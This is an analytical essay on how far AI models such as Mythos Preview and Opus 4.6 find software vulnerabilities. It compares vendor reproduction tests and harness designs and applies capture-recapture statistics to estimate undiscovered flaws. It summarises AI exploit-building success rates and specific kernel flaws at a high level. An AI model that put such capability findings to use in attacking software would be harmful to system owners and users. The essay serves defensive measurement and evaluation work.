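Mythos Preview produced about 2.3 times as many crashes as Opus at the lower tiers, but we can infer little from this about how much more effort Opus would need to match it. Suppose Opus found a fixed number of additional crashes each time its runs doubled. It would need fewer than five times as many runs to catch up if that number were 150, but about 100 times as many if it were 50. Anthropic's figures cover only one run per entry point, so we can't tell which is closer. Even with equal runs, the effort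 may differ, because Mythos Preview may use more computation per run.

At the top tier, Mythos Preview had ten results and Opus had none, which looks more like a difference in kind. If Mythos Preview had 2.3 times Opus's success rate at every tier, it would get all ten tier 5 results about 3% of the time, so a uniform advantage is unlikely but possible. The tiers also measure how much damage a model could do with a flaw, which depends on skill at building attacks as well as finding flaws.

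Anthropic's most lopsided comparison also measures attack-building. Given flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The older model succeeded far less often, but it did sometimes succeed. The decisive test for discovery would be to give Opus 4.6 a hundred runs at each entry point where only Mythos Preview succeeded and count the flaws it still missed.

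### AISLE's test on isolated code

AISLE, a rival company, ran a different test within days of the announcement. It sells an AI system that finds and fixes flaws and can work with models from many developers. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes the test, which gave eight small or cheap models the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Each model got a single request and could not use tools or run code.

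All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, in which the code copies a sender's credentials into a 96-byte space after checking only that their length isn't zero. The smallest model, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, identified the overflow and correctly calculated the 96 bytes available.

The models differed much more on the OpenBSD flaw. Only one of the eight, GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the full chain of three features that causes the crash. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, called the code "robust to such scenarios". Fort calls the frontier jagged because the models' ranking changed from task to task, and concludes that the advantage lies in the system around the model.

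Fort had already done the searching for the models. The FreeBSD kernel has roughly 35,000 source files, and the models saw one function from one of them, with a note that the length came from the network. The OpenBSD prompt also told models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, a step that a finder would otherwise have to think of. *Needles and haystacks*, from another company that sells code scanning, criticises the tests for handing models the relevant code instead of making them find it. Fort largely agrees, describing the tests as narrow probes of what a model can do after a good harness has isolated the code.

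The objection is weaker if someone can pay to run the model on every function. If the model finds a flaw whenever it is shown the function that contains it, nobody has to tell it where to look. The search then costs the number of functions times the price of checking one. But the model must also avoid reporting flaws in functions that have none.

Many of the cheap models failed at this. After a reader noticed that one of them still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code, Fort gave six models both versions, three times each. All 18 runs on the faulty version reported the flaw, but so did 12 of the 18 on the repaired one. Three models raised a false alarm every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b never did. A program that always answered "overflow" would also have scored perfectly on the faulty code. The models' correct arithmetic suggests that they did more than that, but the original result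 of eight out of eight is much weaker evidence than it first seemed.

### What changes when the model gets the whole file

Two other vendors made the test more like real discovery by giving the models the whole file. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes eight runs with each of five public models, which were simply asked to find the vulnerability. No run fully identified either flaw. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 named the wrong function all eight times. On the FreeBSD file, it mentioned the right function in seven runs, but never as its main finding. The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function.

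Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a harness with one more step. The model first planned how to divide the file into pieces, and then a separate run examined each piece and could consult the rest of the code. In the FreeBSD case, the faulty function was piece 30 of 42. This time Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts.

| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
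|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, eight cheap models | One function and hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 | Whole file | 7 of 8 runs, as a secondary finding | 0 of 8 runs |
| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 | One function | 8 of 8 runs in part | 1 of 8 runs in full, 7 in part |
| Vidoc Security, Opus 4.6 | Whole file, divided by the model | 3 of 3 attempts | 3 of 3 attempts |
| Vidoc Security, GPT-5.4 | Whole file, divided by the model | 3 of 3 attempts | 0 of 3 attempts |

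Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in none of Semgrep's eight runs but in all three of Vidoc's attempts. The vendors used different prompts and grading, and each Vidoc attempt included many separate runs, so it also cost more. Even so, the difference is a serious problem for anyone inferring a limit from a flat curve. Semgrep's runs alone would have suggested that the flaw was beyond Opus 4.6, when the obstacle was mostly how the harness presented the file.

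Niels Provos, who committed the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, reached a similar result with his own open-source harness. He reports on the APNIC Blog that Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code but didn't demonstrate it. With some steering, Opus 4.6 then wrote a fuzzer for that one function, which found the trigger within seconds, although only two of 4.3 billion sequence numbers worked. Fuzzing became easy once a model had isolated the right function and set up the right conditions, whereas fuzzing the whole system had seemed hopeless for this flaw. Provos knew exactly where the flaw was, so this was a reproduction rather than a test of search. In a later run on other software, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw that nobody had reported. Provos puts the cost at $30 to $150 per investigation.

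The FFmpeg flaw is the best remaining candidate for one that the older models can't find. In Vidoc Security's tests, neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.4 reproduced it in three attempts each, though both flagged problems in the same area of the code. But six failures would be unsurprising even if each attempt had a 30% chance of success. Anthropic put in far more effort, running the stronger model on FFmpeg several hundred times.

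The whole-file tests also share a bias. They start from flaws that Mythos Preview found and check whether older models can find them too, so an older model can match Mythos but never beat it. A fair comparison would also start from flaws that other finders discovered. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* did this for one class of flaw, in which users of a web application can see other people's records by changing an identifier. Mythos placed 15th of 17 setups by the share of known flaws it found. Semgrep warns that it graded Mythos differently and that Mythos was looking for many types of flaw at once, so the ranking isn't reliable. The result still suggests that a model can lead in one class of flaw and trail in another.

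### Searching a whole codebase cheaply

AISLE answered the objection about pointing with a scanner called nano-analyzer. According to Fort's *System Over Model*, a cheap model writes a short security briefing on each file, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews its own findings over several rounds. The model can search the code for text but can't run it. It reads every file, so it doesn't decide where to look.

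Fort first tested the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw. Across six models, 13 of 18 runs found the flaw, and 17 of 18 raised no false alarm on the repaired version. GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm every time in the earlier test, now raised none, so the review rounds seem to have helped a great deal. Since the scanner analyzes each file separately, a scan of the entire kernel should have the same chance of finding this flaw.

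The scan of the full FreeBSD kernel covered 7.5 million lines in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, and Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 it ranked highest. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same part of the system as the known flaw. A memory error in networking code appeared to be 26 years old, but its severity was still undecided when Fort wrote. The fees for all the models came to under $100, including those for a scan of OpenBSD.

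This is the most direct evidence that broad search with weak models can find old flaws in well-known software. The comparison with Anthropic's $20,000 is still unfair, because the $100 excludes the cost of the people who reviewed the findings and built the demonstrations. The finds also aren't equivalent, since Fort doesn't list the 27-year-old TCP flaw among the OpenBSD results. On 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full commercial system had found, the simple scanner was reliable on only a handful, and some went undetected by every model in the test. For cheap models, p may be near zero on those undetected flaws, though three runs each can't establish that.

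In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar then repeated the experiment on about 50 files with two models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Both models seemed to fail in the first pass. Gemma 4 31B dismissed the flaw because it hallucinated a length check, but it found the flaw in all 17 repeat runs. GPT-OSS-20b detected the flaw but dropped it when its three review rounds disagreed. In later tries, the finding survived review 11 times out of 14. The first pass alone would have understated what these small models can do, because their failures were mostly bad luck.

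Repeating the scan did not eliminate false alarms. Gemma's first pass produced 30 findings, and when clearbluejar checked them against the code, only one was a real defect, unrelated to the FreeBSD flaw. At that rate, a scan of all 35,000 files would produce about 21,000 reports. In an extra stage, the same model was asked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code. This cut the 30 findings to five and kept the FreeBSD flaw in all five tests. The author teaches a course on building such systems, but also published the code and raw results.

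Extra runs raise the chance of a false alarm by the same formula as the chance of a find. If a model wrongly flags a sound file in 5% of runs and the errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of flagging that file at least once in 20 runs. Keeping only findings that several runs agree on reduces false alarms but can discard real flaws, as happened with GPT-OSS-20b. Anthropic's harness avoids most false alarms about memory errors by running the program and using an automatic detector to confirm the crash. Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive on FFmpeg. A success-versus-runs curve is therefore much better evidence for a system with such a check than for one that only reads code. The check doesn't work for flaws that don't cause a crash, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that we can't tell whether Anthropic's examples are representative without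 the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output.

Anthropic benefits if people credit the model, and AISLE benefits if they credit the system. In April AISLE described detection of the FreeBSD flaw as commoditised. Vlcek's later *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, also from AISLE, argued that discovery in general is not becoming a commodity, and recommended the company's product for finding what public models miss. The two claims are compatible, because Vlcek accepts that reproducing published flaws has become easy. But this also limits what the April experiment shows, since it consisted of reproducing published flaws. In October 2026 AISLE announced that it was joining Cohere, which makes language models, so it may soon also benefit if people credit the model.

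### Planted flaws

Nobody knows how many natural flaws a finder has missed, so experimenters can plant flaws in a program and count how many a system finds. The largest exercise of this kind is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in those programs without human help.

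*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later used the C and C++ programs from the 2025 final to test a system that combines language models with fuzzing. The models divide each program by what its parts do, examine one function at a time, and describe each suspicious spot. Other models check these descriptions and try to write an input that causes a crash. The system found 36 of the 40 flaws, or 90%, but with a sample this small, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 76% and 97%. The developers worked on the system after the final, so they could have adjusted it to the final's problems.

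A system that finds 90% of planted flaws might not find 90% of the flaws in Firefox. Years of review and fuzzing have removed the easy flaws from old software, while planted flaws are new. People also tend to plant the kinds of mistakes they know, and a competition needs flaws that a computer can confirm. Sheng and colleagues count only flaws that reliably cause a detectable crash, which would exclude the Firefox flaw in which a privileged process trusted an image it shouldn't have. Contestants also know in advance that there are flaws to find.

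Designers can make planted flaws harder to find by copying the structure of old natural ones or by spreading a mistake across distant parts of a program. Planting a flaw that no human expert could find would still be difficult, because a human has to think of it first. It isn't impossible, since devising a flaw is easier than finding one, but a planted set is better for measuring how reliably a system finds familiar kinds of flaw than for detecting deep insight.

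Planted flaws are very good for separating the model's contribution from the harness's. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) combined a tiny model with 1.2 billion parameters with hand-written patterns for spotting suspicious code, a hand-made collection of attack inputs and an automatic crash detector. This pipeline found all nine planted flaws. Without the hand-made parts, the same model caused none of the nine crashes and pointed to the correct line for only two. Nearly all of the pipeline's ability came from its human designers, who had in effect supplied much of the answer, so crediting the perfect score to the model would be badly misleading.

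Differences in harnesses and expertise weaken the evidence on both sides of the dispute over Mythos Preview. A skilled team can make a weak model look strong on a known target, so AISLE's reproductions may partly measure Fort's expertise. Likewise, running an older model in a poor harness can make a newer one look like a breakthrough. The cleanest experiment would test both models in several harnesses, give each combination the same budget, and include targets the harness builders had never seen.

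### Adding human experts

None of these experiments gave people the same targets and budgets as the AI systems. They can show that an older model finds a flaw, or that a newer one needs fewer runs, but they did not measure the rate at which people find flaws, so they cannot show how AI compares with people.

Equal budgets would be a poor rule for such a trial on heavily audited software. If an expert costs $240,000 a year, the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD would pay for one month. A flaw that takes ten expert-years to find on average would have less than a 1% chance of turning up in that month, and one that takes a thousand would have less than a 0.01% chance. The human team would probably find neither, so the trial couldn't distinguish a flaw that merely takes people a long time to find from one that they practically couldn't find.

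Less carefully audited programs would be more informative, because they contain flaws that an expert can find in days or weeks. Ten experts could each spend a week on the same program, working alone and without AI, while an AI system made a few hundred runs on it. The experts' salaries would come to about $46,000 per program. A flaw that three of the ten experts found would have a human rate of roughly 0.36 per expert-week, and one that nine found would have a rate of about 2.3. The AI's runs would give a value of p for each flaw. A ratio of AI to human rates that stayed about the same as the flaws got harder for people would favour broad search, while a steadily rising ratio would favour deep insight. Flaws that only the AI found would need a second round with more experts, because ten expert-weeks without a find rule out only rates above about 0.3 per expert-week.

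## How capture-recapture estimates the flaws nobody has found

When two people search the same program separately, capture-recapture uses the overlap between their finds to estimate how many flaws both of them missed. The larger the share of flaws that both found, the fewer are probably left within their reach. Biologists use the method to count animals they can't catch all at once, and statisticians have used it to correct the US census for people the count missed.

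### Two samples

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains the method with frogs. A biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go. A week later the biologist catches 62 frogs, and six of them have marks. If the marked frogs have mixed with the others, the share with marks should be about the same in the second catch as in the whole pond:

m / n2 = n1 / N

Here n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of frogs in both, and N is the number in the pond. Solving the equation for N gives

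N = n1 n2 / m

which is 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424 frogs. For software, the frogs are flaws and the catches are two independent reviews. Together the reviews found 97 different flaws, so the estimate implies that both missed about 327.

This formula tends to give slightly too high a number when the overlap is small, and it fails if there is no overlap at all. Chapman's correction deals with both problems by adding one to each count:

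N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

It gives 377 frogs. Another version gives 439, with a standard error of about 174. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) used that version in *Inferring the size of the causal universe* to estimate how many causes and effects people can name.

Luck affects the estimate much more than the choice of formula does. In a pond of 220 frogs, the second catch would include six or fewer marked frogs about 2% of the time. In a pond of 1,100, it would include six or more about 2% of the time. A 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 220 to 1,100, a fivefold range. If all three counts were ten times larger, the interval would be proportionally much narrower, from about 3,400 to 5,400. Precision depends mainly on the overlap, so two teams can find hundreds of flaws each and still learn little about the total if they have only three or four in common. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson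 (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, noted that most research on the method in software had published only single estimates, without intervals.

### Two hunts with repairs in between

Maintainers usually fix a flaw soon after someone reports it, so a second team can't find it again. The removal method works with this instead of against it. Suppose two hunts take equal effort, and each catches the same share p of the flaws present at the time. The first catches n1 = pN. The second has only N − n1 flaws left to find, so it catches n2 = p(N − n1). Dividing the second equation by the first gives n2 / n1 = 1 − n1 / N, and therefore

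N = n1² / (n1 − n2)

Suppose the first hunt finds 80 flaws, and the second finds 60 new ones plus 20 that the first had already found. The estimated total is 80 × 80 / 20 = 320 flaws. By that estimate, each hunt found a quarter of the flaws, and 180 remain undiscovered.

Aggarwal and Singh give this example in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a post published by HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for bug reports. They compare it with an imagined AI system that finds 800 flaws and then 720, which gives an estimate of 8,000, and conclude that flaws were probably always dense. But all four counts are hypothetical, so they only illustrate the formula.

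The removal estimate is also very unstable, because it divides by the difference between two similar numbers. With 320 flaws and a 25% chance of catching each, chance typically shifts the difference of 20 by about 12 in either direction. A second catch of 72 instead of 60 would raise the estimate from 320 to 800, and a second catch larger than the first would make it negative. The estimate also comes out too low when some flaws are harder to find than others, because the first hunt removes mostly easy ones and the second catch then falls faster than the number of remaining flaws. If the second team has better tools, the estimate comes out too high.

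### Flaws that only one or two finders have seen

With more than two searches, we can count how many of them found each flaw. f1 is the number of flaws that exactly one search found, f2 is the number that exactly two found, and f0 is the unknown number that none found. If f1 is large and f2 is small, the program probably has many more flaws that nobody has seen.

Anne Chao's estimator makes this precise. Suppose first that all flaws are equally easy and that the searches find each one λ times on average. By the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events, the expected shares of flaws found zero, one and two times are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. The square of the second share divided by twice the third equals the first, so

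f0 = f1² / (2 f2)

If some flaws are harder to find than others, the true f0 is on average larger than the formula's estimate, because the unseen flaws are disproportionately the hard ones. The formula therefore gives a lower bound. With k searches, a small correction multiplies the estimate by (k − 1)/k.

Suppose five reviewers together find 100 flaws in a program, of which 60 were found by only one reviewer, 20 by two and 20 by three. The formula gives 0.8 × 60² / 40 = 72 undiscovered flaws, so the program probably had at least 172 flaws in total.

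The Good-Turing estimate instead gives the probability that the next report will describe a new flaw. The five reviewers produced 160 reports, counting duplicates. Whichever report arrived last would have been new only if nobody else had reported the same flaw, which is true of 60 of the 160. The chance that the next report is new is about 60/160, or 38%. In general it is f1 / n, where n is the number of reports.

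Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied both estimators to fuzzing. The name stands for "software testing as species discovery". Each input that the fuzzer generates corresponds to one animal that an ecologist catches, and each path an input can take through the program corresponds to a species. Böhme mostly counted paths because crashes are too rare to show progress. The main example is a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images:

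| Time | Paths found | Found once | Found twice | Estimated total | Chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | about 6,370 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 | 0.8 in a million |
| 7 days | 5,392 | not given | not given | 5,408 | not given |

The Good-Turing estimates were much more stable than the obvious alternative, the time since the last discovery. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier, although the estimate implied one about every minute and a half. After 24 hours, it had last found one 31 seconds earlier, although the estimate implied one about every 15 minutes.

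The estimated totals were less reliable. After a day, they put the fuzzer's share of the paths it could reach at 98%, but it went on to find nearly 300 more, so the true share was at most 95%. One likely reason is that the fuzzer concentrates on inputs that reached new paths, so later inputs are not the same kind of random sample as earlier ones. Ten minutes into the campaign, Böhme's method predicted that the share of the program's statements the fuzzer had run would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. Over about eight months of computing time on six programs, Böhme found the estimators reasonably accurate overall, with errors that shrank as the campaigns went on.

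These estimators are hard to check on large programs because nobody knows the true totals. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) proposed testing twelve of them on artificial programs built so that their reachable parts are known. For 32 real programs, they planned to change the length of time that counts as one sample, for instance from 15 minutes to an hour, which should barely change a reliable estimate.

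Many flaws can remain even when the chance of finding a new one is low. If a program has a thousand flaws and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being found per input, the chance of finding any of them is only about one in a million per input. Böhme also limits every claim to inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. A flaw that none of those inputs can trigger doesn't affect the estimate, even if it would be obvious to a person reading the code. An estimate based on expert reviews has the same limitation, because it covers only flaws that the experts had some chance of finding with their methods.

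### What happens when the assumptions fail

The two-sample estimate assumes that the population is closed, meaning that no flaws appear or disappear between the searches. It also assumes that the searches are independent, that all flaws are equally easy to find, and that someone has correctly identified the duplicates. Software breaks all four assumptions, and some of the resulting errors raise the estimate while others lower it.

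| Problem | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Some flaws are easier than others for both finders | Too low |
| The finders share tools, training or tips | Too low |
| The finders divide the code between them | Too high |
| Maintainers fix the first finder's flaws before the second starts | Too high |
| New code adds flaws between the searches | Too high for the original code |
| Someone counts two reports of one flaw as two flaws | Too high |
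| Someone counts reports of two flaws as one flaw | Too low |
| Some reports are false alarms | Too high |

If some flaws are much harder to find than others, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, which each of two teams has a 50% chance of finding, and 900 hard ones, which each team has a 1% chance of finding. Each team finds about 59 flaws, about 25 of which the other team also finds. The formula estimates that there are 139 flaws in total, when there are 1,000. The teams would conclude that they had missed about 46, when they had missed about 907. More searches improve the estimate, but slowly. With ten such teams, Chao's lower bound would be about 570.

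Flaws don't actually need to be equally easy for the two-sample estimate to work. Let a be the average chance that the first finder finds a flaw, b the average chance for the second, and c the covariance between their chances, which measures how far the same flaws are easy for both. The expected overlap is N(ab + c), so the estimate comes out at roughly

N × ab / (ab + c)

If c is zero, the estimate is about right, even if each finder finds some flaws far more easily than others. The estimate is too low if c is positive and too high if c is negative. Differences in the finders' overall skill don't matter, since they change a and b but not c. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends mainly on whether the two finders, human or AI, find the same flaws easy.

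Division of labour makes c negative. Suppose two reviewers each concentrate on a different half of a program, with an 18% chance of finding each flaw in their own half and a 2% chance in the other. Each finds 10% of the flaws overall, so if they searched independently, both would find the same 1%. These reviewers have only 0.36% in common, which makes the estimate 2.8 times too high. If they divided the code completely, they would have no finds in common and the first formula would give no answer. Sharing information has the opposite effect, because a reviewer who reads a colleague's report and searches for similar mistakes will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

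Repairs break the assumption of a closed population. If a program has 1,000 flaws and two teams each find a tenth, the expected overlap is ten and the estimate is correct. But suppose maintainers fix half of the first team's 100 finds before the second team starts. The second team then finds 95 of the remaining 950, about five of which the first team also found, and the estimate rises to 1,900. In *Vulnerability Forecasting*, Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020) describe avoiding this by having a security team leave its finds unfixed until a second team has searched. They add that the result may be of little use if developers are changing the code quickly, because new flaws soon replace the fixed ones.

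Flaws are harder to match than frogs with coloured bands. One report may describe a mistake by its cause and another may describe the same mistake by the crash it produces, or one repair may fix several mistakes. Berenberg and Bagrow had a similar problem because people described the same cause or effect in different words, so they used a language-processing program to merge phrases with nearly the same meaning. A stricter rule for merging would have left less overlap and raised their estimate.

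False alarms add to the total number of reports but almost never to the overlap, so they make the estimate too high. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) showed this in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, where they compared a text search for links between parts of a computer-checked proof with a complete index of the true links. About 82% of the search's matches were real, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number, which is one divided by 0.82. If a fifth of each bug-hunting team's reports are wrong, and the two teams' false alarms never coincide, the errors multiply and the estimate is about 1.56 times the true number.

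*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) shows that an estimate is possible even when nobody can match the reports. Two inspectors each count the defects in many items, and the estimate is based on how closely their counts correlate. The method assumes that defects are scattered at random, with the same average per item. Software flaws tend to cluster in certain files, so both counts would rise together there, and the estimate would be too low.

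These errors are dangerous because the data don't reveal them. Two searches provide three counts: the flaws found only by the first, only by the second, and by both. There are also three unknowns, the total and each finder's success rate, so no data remain to check whether the searches were independent. For the frogs, the three counts are 35, 56 and 6. The pond would hold about 750 frogs instead of 424 if being in the first catch doubled a frog's odds of being in the second, and about 260 if it halved them. All three totals fit the data perfectly. A third search lets researchers estimate dependence between pairs of searches, but not dependence that involves all three at once.

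Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested how often such failures go unnoticed by estimating an AI agent's actions from several incomplete logs when the true count was known. In one live experiment, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, after Theodoro excluded 23 runs with integrity problems. In simulations, Theodoro made the other logs lose a further fifth of the actions that one log could never see. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider. An evaluator therefore has to judge the assumptions from how the searches were organised, and should show how the estimate changes under plausible amounts of dependence between them.

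### The record in software inspections

Software engineers began using these methods in the early 1970s. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the first use to Harlan Mills, who planted mistakes in a program before testing. If testers found 60% of the planted mistakes, Mills assumed they had found 60% of the real ones. Critics objected that planted mistakes are much easier to find, which would make the estimated number of real ones too low. In 1973, Basin used the two-sample method, which replaces the planted mistakes with the mistakes a second tester finds.

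In 1992 Eick and colleagues applied capture-recapture to inspections in which several people read a document separately before meeting to discuss its defects. An estimate of the remaining defects could show whether another inspection was worthwhile. They studied 13 review sessions, according to Takamatsu and colleagues, but didn't know the true number of defects in any of them. The best check available was to ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and they said yes. This is weak support, because the inspectors couldn't account for defects they had missed.

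In *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods* (1993), Vander Wiel and Votta used simulations to study what happens when the wildlife assumptions don't hold. According to Geer, they recommended grouping flaws by difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group, provided that reviewers' findings overlapped in every group. This would fix the example with easy and hard flaws if there were enough overlap among the hard ones, but the expected number of hard flaws found by both teams is only about 0.09 out of 900. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that unmet assumptions led to estimates that were too low. Their inspectors looked for spelling and grammar errors in a text, and sorting the errors into classes improved the results.

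Briand and colleagues ran the first test on real software documents with a known number of defects. Professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected requirements documents, including a 17-page cash machine specification that contained 29 defects. The researchers treated every combination of two, three or more inspectors as a separate team and compared each team's estimate with the true count.

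Every method's typical estimate was too low. No method was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors, and with three, even the best had a typical error of more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, methods that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had typical errors of 5% to 16%. Chao's estimators generally had the smallest typical errors, but they occasionally produced extreme overestimates, especially for small teams.

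The researchers preferred one of these methods, the jackknife, because it rarely failed. It leaves out each inspector in turn, counts the defects the team would have lost, and uses this to estimate what one more inspector would add. In its simplest form, it adds f1 (k − 1)/k to the number of defects found. For the five reviewers in the earlier example, who found 100 flaws, it gives an estimate of 148, compared with 172 from Chao's method. The longer journal version, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000), also tried to correct the estimates using errors from earlier inspections, but this had theoretical limits, which the data confirmed.

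The 2004 review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that most of the basic theory came from biostatistics. It found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife estimator, which allows some flaws to be harder to find than others, and that the field needed more experience of using capture-recapture in practice.

The errors of 5% to 16% would probably be much larger for a browser or an operating system. NASA's inspectors all read the same short document, and a team could expect to find a large share of its defects. A security expert examines only a small part of a large program, and earlier experts have already removed most of the easy flaws. Experts' findings are therefore likely to overlap less, and the flaws to vary more in how hard they are to find, than in any of the inspection studies.

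### Sparse or dense

Geer, then the security chief of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, wanted to use capture-recapture to settle a policy question. Bruce Schneier had asked in *The Atlantic* in 2014 whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one of six vulnerabilities in a program removes a sixth of the problem, but fixing one of six thousand makes no noticeable difference. If vulnerabilities are that dense, the effort might be better spent on limiting the damage from attacks or replacing software so quickly that attackers can't keep up. Eric Rescorla had similarly questioned ten years earlier whether finding security holes was a good idea at all.

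Geer proposed hiring three or more independent teams to attack the same target, or three or more firms to scan the same code, and comparing what they found. He also suggested treating a program's patch history as a series of removals. If patches continued at a steady rate for many years, that would suggest that flaws are too dense for repairs to reduce, although Geer warned that one patch may fix several flaws. The result also depends on how hard people search each year and whether old code runs out of flaws. Geer knew of nobody who had used either method to count zero-days. He expected difficulties because finders vary widely in skill and the most skilled don't discuss their work.

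In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues that counting undiscovered flaws is the wrong goal because the supply is unlimited in practice. Spring describes two more optimistic views. Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but unevenly spread, so removing the easy ones would still help a lot, while Geer thought they were scarce enough for someone to corner the world market in them. Spring uses results from the theory of computation to reject the optimism in both views.

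Spring's argument starts with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, including whether they can violate a security policy. Therefore, no general method can list all the vulnerabilities in every program. Spring then compares vulnerabilities to fractions, which are dense, meaning there is always another one between any two. Spring holds that the argument applies to real computers despite their finite memory, because a program connected to a network can receive unlimited input. Even an isolated program has far too many possible states for anyone to check. Spring recommends investing in fast patches and resilient systems while continuing to write software carefully.

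The recommendation is sensible, but it doesn't need such a strong premise, and the theorems don't support the premise. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't imply that any particular program has even one flaw, let alone an unlimited number. Engineers can prove that some programs have specific security properties, and Spring accepts that this works best when they develop the program and the proof together. A list of flaws can also be finite even if nobody can confirm that it is complete.

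Much of the disagreement comes from what Spring counts as a vulnerability. If a flaw is a mistake that someone could repair, a program with a finite amount of code has a finite number of them. One missing length check can let an attacker put a program into a practically unlimited number of bad states, but it counts as one flaw because adding the check removes them all. Spring counts any condition that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unstated one. For example, a server that answers address look-ups from anyone on the internet may be working as intended in one organisation and be a vulnerability in another. Vulnerabilities in this sense can keep appearing without any change to the code, as policies change and systems are combined in new ways. That supports Spring's conclusion that the search is never finished, but it means that the population isn't closed, not that one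 version of a program contains an unlimited number of mistakes.

The best reply to Spring, though, is that the total number of flaws matters less than how much effort each further one takes to find. Suppose a program had infinitely many flaws, each ten times as hard to find as the last. Defenders who fixed the first six would make attackers' work a million times harder, even though infinitely many flaws remained. A program with only a hundred flaws, all easy to find, would be far more dangerous. Calling flaws "sparse" or "dense" therefore makes sense only for a stated amount of effort, as does saying that a flaw "could not be found".

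If independent teams with confirmed reports rarely find the same flaws, capture-recapture implies that there must be many flaws within reach of such teams. But a large overlap doesn't show that flaws are sparse. Adding a million flaws that neither team had any realistic chance of finding wouldn't change how many each team found or how many both found, so the estimate would be the same.

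## What the overlap between AI and human findings can show

An evaluator can apply the two-sample formula to a list of flaws found by human experts and a list found by an AI system. Suppose the experts find 100 flaws in a program, the AI finds 300, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 100 × 300 / 10 = 3,000 flaws in total. These counts don't support the conclusion that many of the 290 flaws found only by the AI were beyond the experts' ability to find.

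### Two worlds with the same counts

In world A, the program has 3,000 flaws, and human experts could find any of them. The experts have a 3.3% chance of finding each flaw, and the AI has a 10% chance. The experts find 100 flaws and the AI finds 300, including 10 of the 100 that the experts found.

World B also has 3,000 flaws, but human experts cannot find 2,000 of them. They find 10% of the other 1,000, again 100 flaws. The AI finds 10% of all 3,000, or 300 flaws, including 10 of the experts' 100.

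All three counts are the same in both worlds. In world A, the AI has only searched more, and human experts with a larger budget would eventually have found all 300 flaws that it found. In world B, humans could not have found about 200 of the 300 flaws on any budget.

The counts match because the AI is equally likely to find each flaw, so its list is a random sample of the program's flaws. That list therefore includes about 10% of whatever the experts found, regardless of how much else they could have found. The estimated total is correct in both cases, but it doesn't settle the dispute, which is about how much of that total people can find. Low overlap alone shows only that the program has many flaws relative to the lengths of the lists.

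### Adding a second human team

Suppose a second human team searches independently and also finds 100 flaws. In world A, the two human lists share about 3 flaws. In world B they share about 10, because both teams are drawing on the same 1,000 flaws. Comparing the two human lists therefore gives an estimate of 3,000 total flaws in world A and 1,000 in world B. Comparing a human list with the AI's list gives 3,000 in both worlds. A human-only estimate far below the human–AI estimate suggests that the AI is finding flaws that people rarely or never find.

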